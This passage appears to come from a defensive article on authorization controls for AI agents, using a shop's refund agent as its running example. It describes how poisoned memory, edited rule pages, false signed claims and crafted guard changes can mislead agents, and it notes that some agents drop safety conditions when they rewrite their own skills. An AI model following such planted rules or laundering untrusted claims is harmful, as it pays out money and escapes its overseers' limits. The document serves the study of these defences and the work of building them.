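The allowed actions stay inside *B* however someone edits the documents. Zhang and Zhang prove a result of this kind, assuming that every protected action goes through a monitor the agent can't alter, that the monitor correctly identifies everything an action could do, and that authority passed to other agents also stays within a ceiling. For the shop, this means the payment system must accept refunds only from the gate, and the refund tool must do nothing except pay refunds.

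*Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language for agents in which both the user's permissions and a ceiling set by the application must allow each effect. A small program checks every call before the tool runs.

Suppose the shop lets its agent read the refund page but gives the gate these two Cedar rules:

```
// Ceiling: $500 per order, or whatever a manager approved
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
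        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { context.amount + resource.refundedSoFar <= 500 ||
       context.amount + resource.refundedSoFar
         <= resource.approvedUpTo };

// Never more than the customer paid
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { context.amount + resource.refundedSoFar
         > resource.pricePaid };
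```

Both rules count what the shop has already refunded on the order, so the agent can't get around them by splitting a refund. The page's own limit is still $200, and the agent has to apply it. Here is what a bad edit to the page could do if the agent follows it:

| Edit | Effect below the ceiling |
|---|---|
| The limit becomes $2,000 | The agent pays up to $500 on its own, and the gate blocks the rest |
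| "Damaged in transit" now includes damage at home | The agent pays $350 for a lamp that the customer dropped |
| The limit becomes $20 because of a typo | Nearly every request waits for a manager |
| "Refunds are suspended until further notice" | The agent refuses everyone |

Without a ceiling, raising the limit to $2,000 exposed the shop to $15,000 of unreviewed refunds a week, from 30 requests. If 20 of those requests are for $500 or less and average $300, a $500 ceiling reduces the exposed amount to $6,000. A $200 ceiling would reduce it to zero, but a programmer would have to change the code whenever the manager wanted a higher limit. Anyone who can edit the page can raise its limit as far as the ceiling, so the shop should set the ceiling no higher than the highest limit it expects to need.

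The last two edits still work just as well, because a gate can't make the agent pay a refund. The shop could test each new version of the page on a set of ordinary refund requests before publishing it, and alert the manager if refusals suddenly rise. *Agenra* addresses a related problem by analyzing whether a change to the permissions would stop an agent from completing its declared tasks.

### Guards that can only become stricter

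Software can also check that a change makes a rule stricter, if the rule is written in a formal language. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to skills, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent uses for a particular kind of task. Some agents rewrite their own skills to become more efficient and may drop a safety condition when they do.

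In their system, Edge SkillGuard, a model translates a skill's permission conditions into a formal guard when someone installs the skill. A program outside the model then checks each request against the guard. If *G* is the current guard and *G*′ a proposed replacement, an automated change takes effect only if

*G*′ ⇒ *G*

A check lets a new guard replace the current one without the owner's approval only if the current guard would also accept every request the new one accepts. Zhan and colleagues had six model configurations write 12 changes that tightened a guard for unlocking a front door and 12 that loosened it. The check allowed all 12 stricter versions and blocked all 12 looser ones.

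The same tests show why a ceiling belongs in code. Models that had the full conditions in prose and could look up the state of the house still carried out an average of 25 percent of unauthorized requests to unlock the door. They often accepted values that were almost right, such as a name with the wrong capitalization or a sensor reading that was a second or two too old. The guard accepted none of these requests. The models were small enough to run locally, so stronger ones might do better.

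A hostile change can still pass the check by adding a condition that hardly any honest request meets. When a model first writes a guard, Edge SkillGuard checks that the guard accepts a reference case, but an attacker could choose a condition that this one case still meets.

### Old copies of a withdrawn permission

Search software usually searches an index, a copy of the documents that it updates from time to time. If the shop's index updates at midnight and the manager lowers the refund limit at 9 a.m., the agent may keep finding the old limit all day. The old limit may also remain in a conversation already under way or in the agent's saved notes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) similarly describes access tokens as stored copies of an earlier permission.

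Google had to solve this problem for Zanzibar, the system that decides who can open files in services such as Drive and Photos. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues call it the "new enemy" problem in *Zanzibar*. Suppose Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If a server checks Bob's access against an old copy of the list, Bob can read the new material.

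Consulting the latest list every time would prevent this, but computers around the world would have to synchronize for each check. Zanzibar uses a weaker condition. When Charlie saves the new material, the application stores a token with it that records the time. Later checks must use a copy of the access list at least as recent as the material:

*T*(list) ≥ *T*(material)

Google's database gives each change an earlier time than any change it led to. Alice removed Bob before Charlie wrote anything, so every copy that meets the condition reflects the removal. Most checks can use a nearby copy, and Zanzibar answers more than 95 percent of all checks within 10 milliseconds.

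The shop could need the same ordering. Suppose the manager suspects fraud and puts 40 damage claims on hold, removes the transit exception from the refund page, and then releases the claims to the agent. If the agent were still using last night's index, it would pay them under the exception. To prevent this, the shop can number each version of its rule collection and stamp every claim with the current number when the manager releases it. The agent then has to wait until its index reflects that version or a later one before deciding the claim.

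This doesn't stop payments that are already under way. The agent might read the exception a minute before the manager removes it and pay a minute afterward. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes an agent that loses its approval to deploy a program. The program and its destination haven't changed, so a check that looks only at those succeeds and the deployment goes ahead. The remedy is to check the approval again at the last point where software can still stop the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) adds that the check and the action must form a single step that nothing can interrupt, or a change can arrive between them.

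The gate also has to check that the approval is for the current version of the request. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* gives the example of a request with two approvals. One is still valid but covers an older version, and the other covers the current version but has been revoked. If the gate checked separately for a valid approval and for an approval of the current version, the request would pass both checks, although neither approval permits the action. Edge SkillGuard ties each temporary permission to a version number for the system's state, so the permission expires when that number changes.

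Some old rules have to stay available. A customer who bought a lamp in November may be entitled to the refund terms that applied then, even if the manager changed them in December. The shop therefore needs to record whether each old version still covers earlier orders or the manager has withdrawn it completely.

### Who wrote the rule, and were they entitled to?

An agent can also act on its own saved notes, which no reviewer has approved. When it rewords a customer's claim that an approval was waived, the claim looks like the agent's own knowledge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls this laundering. A trusted tool can also launder a false claim by repeating it, and an attacker can launder one by planting it several times so that it appears confirmed.

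In Louck's system, software outside the model labels each item with its origin when the agent saves it. The label depends on the channel the item came through, such as an authenticated tool or a webpage, and never on the item's content. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted item is also untrusted. The agent can use an untrusted item for an important action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorizes that exact action. The customer's claim about a waiver would therefore not be enough for a refund, even if the agent rephrased it.

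In Louck's tests on eight models, these attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time, both with no defense and with one that evaluated memories by their content. None succeeded against the origin labels, which also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Genuine information from an untrusted source needed extra confirmation from the user. The system relies on correct labels and honest sources. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67 percent of attacks succeeded.

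*Ghost in the Context* (2026) applies a similar principle to policies by keeping trusted ones in a registry that records who issued each one and what it covers. A document that is merely labeled "system policy" has no authority.

A correct label doesn't settle whether a rule is valid. The warehouse worker who writes about refunds, for example, is a real employee using the shop's real wiki. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, argue that software should also check whether a writer has standing, meaning the right to make a given claim about a given subject. They tested agents that had to choose between two software packages, where one package's description falsely claimed that development of the other had stopped. One agent was misled by this claim in all 72 cases, again in all 72 when each description named its publisher, and in 69 when a valid signature was attached.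 In half of the replies with a signature, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

This is a warning for a shop that signs its documents. A signature proves who wrote a page, but an agent may treat it as proof that the page is right. Louck and colleagues accept a claim only if

speaker = subject, or speaker ∈ Authority(type of claim)

For example, publishers may describe their own packages, and the registry that lists the packages may mark any of them as out of date. For refund limits, the shop could put only the support manager on the authority list. Software would then reject the warehouse worker's $2,000 limit without judging whether the number was plausible.

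Used as a filter, this check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices. But a model has to extract the claims from ordinary prose, and two models given this task often flagged different descriptions. The shop would also need to write its authority lists carefully. If only the support manager may write about refunds, the agent would ignore a safety officer's correct notice that customers can return a recalled heater for a full refund. Louck and colleagues warn that a badly configured check could suppress genuine security warnings in the same way.

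### Do organizations keep such records?

Seventy percent of organizations let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, according to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz (2026) describes in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. About half can see and audit every action their agents take, while 84 percent answered yes to a broader question about visibility into what AI systems access. An audit trail of actions doesn't necessarily include the text of the rules behind them, so probably well under half could trace a refund to a particular version of a page.

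Only a quarter of the respondents named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said this is because organizations find it hard to define a new agent's limits and don't want to disrupt useful work. They postpone the task until they understand the agent better, a day that he said rarely comes.

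Researchers have neglected the problem too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. The works it covers describe many ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to revoke them while an agent is running, let them expire, or audit whether an action was authorized when the agent took it.

The main objection to these controls is that they remove the ease of editing that made documents attractive. A support manager who could change the refund limit in a minute now has to find a reviewer. ContextNest's default mode publishes pages without approval, which its developers consider suitable for personal collections and prototypes. Reviewers may also stop reading carefully, as the testers of Claude Code did after dozens of permission prompts.

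The shop can limit this burden by applying these controls only to the pages that contain binding rules. If those are 12 pages out of several hundred, most editing stays as easy as before. On those 12, changes that make a rule stricter could take effect immediately, as with compiled rules. But a person or a model has to judge whether a change to a prose rule really makes it stricter, so only simple changes, such as a lower refund limit, should skip approval.

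Approvals also have to be quick. If approving a change takes a week, employees will probably announce the new rule in a chat channel and start following it. The agent would keep applying the old rule, while the support team followed one that no reviewer had seen.
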